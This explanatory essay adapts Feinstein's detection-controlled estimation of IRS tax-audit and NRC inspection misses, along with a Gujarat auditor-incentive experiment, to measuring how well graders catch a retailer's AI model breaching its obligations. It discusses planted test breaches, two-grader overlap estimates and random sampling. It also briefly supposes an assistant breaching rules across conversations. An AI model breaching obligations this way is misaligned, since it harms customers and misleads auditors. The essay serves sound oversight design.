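Tax authorities mostly audit returns that look suspicious. These audits show how often the suspicion was right, but not how much evasion there is in returns that look normal. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore also audited a random sample of returns through its Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program. It used the results to estimate total evasion and to improve the formula that selected returns for ordinary audits.

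Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, analysed 2,267 returns from the 1982 programme and 3,050 from 1985. They came from four districts that together resembled the country. The IRS had deliberately included more returns from groups prone to evasion. In 1982, people with their own business filed 32% of the returns in the sample but 11% of those in the population, so each of their returns counts for about a third as much as an average one in the national estimate.

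After this adjustment, examiners found understated taxable income on 66% of returns in 1982 and 64% in 1985. Some of the understatement may have been honest error. Targeted audits might have found a higher rate, but they could not have shown how common understatement was among taxpayers in general.

The retailer's auditor could weight results in the same way. In July, it tests all 15 obligations that a trigger selected and five drawn at random from the other 85, so each of the five represents 17 obligations. The triggered tests find two breaches. If the random tests find one more, the estimate is 2 + 17 = 19 breaches, which puts trigger coverage at 11%. If they find none, the estimate is two breaches and 100% coverage.

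The true coverage is 40%, because three breaches lie outside the trigger. Over many rounds, the estimated number outside the trigger would average three, but a single round can't produce an estimate close to that. The IRS could learn much more from one round because it had thousands of returns.

### Estimating what the examiners missed

Choosing tax returns at random avoids selection bias, but examiners can still miss evasion on the returns they audit. Feinstein estimates how much they missed by modelling evasion and its detection together. The method is named after Feinstein's earlier paper, *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990).

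In its simplest form, p is the probability that a taxpayer evades and q is the probability that the examiner detects evasion if it is there. The probability of finding evasion is

p × q,

and the probability of finding none is

(1 − p) + p × (1 − q) = 1 − p × q.

A clean result can therefore come from an honest taxpayer or from evasion that the examiner missed. In an AI audit, q is the test sensitivity.

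Comparing examiners can show their relative detection rates, but not how common evasion is. Suppose one examiner finds evasion on 60% of returns and another finds it on 30% of similar returns. If nothing else differs, the second examiner's q must be half the first's. But the true evasion rate could be anywhere from 60%, if the first examiner misses nothing, to 100%, if that examiner catches only 60% of evasion.

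To choose between these answers, researchers have to assume the shape of the relationship between a taxpayer's characteristics and the probability of evasion, and likewise for detection. For example, the probability of evasion can't exceed one, so it must level off among the riskiest taxpayers. If detected evasion levels off at 50%, researchers may infer that nearly all of these taxpayers evade and that examiners miss half of the evasion. A different assumed curve would split the same 50% differently between evasion and detection. Feinstein gives an example in which both probabilities follow exponential curves and no amount of data can separate the average level of evasion from the average level of detection.

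The model also assumes that examiners never report evasion where there is none, and that the choice of examiner affects detection but not evasion. An AI grader that raises false alarms would violate the first assumption. If an auditor gave the most difficult conversations to the best grader, the model's estimate of that grader's skill could reflect the difficulty of the conversations.

The 1991 version is more realistic because it allows for examiners finding only part of the evasion on a return. The share they detect can be anything from 0 to 1, and the amount found is that share multiplied by the amount evaded. Among the 43 examiners with at least 15 cases in each year, the proportion of returns on which they found evasion ranged from 25% to over 90%. After allowing for differences between the returns, Feinstein estimated that examiners found about half of all evasion. Estimating total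 evasion therefore requires multiplying the amount found by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985.

In 1976, the IRS had examiners repeat some audits with information records that the original examiners did not normally see, and they found considerable further evasion. From this and other special studies, the IRS estimated that people who filed returns evaded $46.2 billion in tax in 1982. Feinstein later used a different method and reached a similar estimate of $47 billion, plus or minus $7.8 billion.

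That agreement is reassuring about the total, but other results are less stable. In Feinstein's model, senior examiners detected less than junior ones in 1982 (37% against 50%) but more in 1985 (52% against 34%). Examiners also appear slightly worse at detecting overstated deductions than hidden income, although deductions usually leave a paper trail. If examiners actually found all the overstated deductions, the multiplier for 1985 would rise from 1.96 to 2.77. Feinstein warns that the model is better at comparing examiners than at measuring how much they all miss.

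### Violations that persist between inspections

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, applied the approach to more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This version models the rate of violations in each inspection period and allows a violation to persist from one inspection to the next.

Persistence makes inspection results harder to interpret. Suppose ten new violations begin between one inspection and the next, the plant repairs everything the inspectors find, and the rest remain. If v violations exist just before an inspection and the inspectors detect a share q, they leave (1 − q) × v behind. The number settles when the ten new violations replace the ones the plant repairs, so

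q × v = 10.

The inspectors then find ten violations each time, whatever q is:

| Share that each inspection detects | Violations found each time | Violations still hidden afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 10 | 30 |

A regulator who saw only the middle column could not tell these situations apart. If an inspector who detected 90% replaced one who detected 50%, the number found would jump to 18 at the next inspection, then fall back towards ten. Changing inspectors can therefore reveal a backlog, if the plant did not deteriorate at the same time. The retailer's auditor could similarly change graders, and a jump in breaches found would be a reason to doubt earlier passes.

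Feinstein also examined whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences at the plants. A relationship would give the estimates some independent support, because the occurrences don't depend on what an inspector noticed.

In 2013 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the NRC analyse why its regional offices still differed in how they identified and resolved findings. A region that reports fewer findings may have safer plants or less thorough inspectors, and the number of findings alone can't show which.

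### Checking the inspectors directly

Repeating some inspections is a more direct way to measure what inspectors miss. It can also expose inspectors who see a violation but don't report it, as a separate experiment in Gujarat showed. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, when the true figures were typically higher.

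The experiment covered 473 of the plants in the inspection study. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, and the plants reduced their pollution.

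The experiment introduced these reforms as a package, so it can't show how much the random checks contributed. It is still relevant to the retailer, which also chooses and pays its auditor, because selecting obligations better will not help much if the auditor has a reason to report a pass.

Unlike a tax authority, an AI auditor can add made-up breaches to the real conversations. If it adds 40 and the grader flags 30 of them, test sensitivity is about 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If the grader flags breaches in 3% of the real conversations, the true rate is probably nearer 4%, assuming no false alarms. Adding breaches measures q without an assumed curve, but only for breaches as hard to notice as the invented ones.

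Two graders can also read the same conversations. Suppose one flags 40 breaches, the other flags 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first grader caught two-thirds of the breaches the second found. If their mistakes are independent, the first grader also caught about two-thirds of all breaches, so there are about 60 in total and both graders missed about ten. If they tend to miss the same breaches, as two graders who read only transcripts would, the total is higher. Payment records could reveal some of the breaches both missed, much as outside information did for the IRS in 1976.

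### Where the comparison with AI fails

Plants and taxpayers are numerous and mostly separate, but a deployed model is one system whose failures recur across all its users. If 5% of 1,000 plants break a rule and an inspector visits 100 at random, the inspector will find about five of the 50 violators, and the other 45 will continue to break the rule. If the retailer's assistant breaches an obligation in 5% of its conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one breach, and one repair could protect every customer.

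Random sampling of conversations is therefore much more useful than the inspection studies suggest, as long as the breach is fairly common. But because the same breach recurs across conversations, missing it does more harm than overlooking one polluting plant. An auditor who skips the rule on private orders may leave every customer exposed.

Obligations are more like plants, since finding a breach of the refund rule doesn't repair a breach of the privacy rule. However, they are less separate than plants because they share an AI model. There are also far fewer obligations than taxpayers. With 100 obligations and a few new breaches a year, the retailer's auditor could not estimate a statistical model as detailed as Feinstein's.

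The outcomes also differ, because the studies in Gujarat and US workplaces measured how owners responded to inspections, including any fear of penalties. Those effects would carry over to AI audits only if developers have a similar reason to take them seriously. Where an auditor can only recommend repairs, the benefit of targeting could be larger or smaller.

A field trial on AI systems would also need more than a large number of companies. Suppose 480 retailers took part, as many as the plants in each Gujarat group, but rented their models from only four suppliers. If each supplier served 120 retailers and the correlation between the results of retailers with the same supplier was 0.2, the formula for similar cases gives an effective sample of

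480 / (1 + 119 × 0.2) = 19.

The trial would need to spread its retailers over many more suppliers, or compare different ways of choosing obligations within each retailer.
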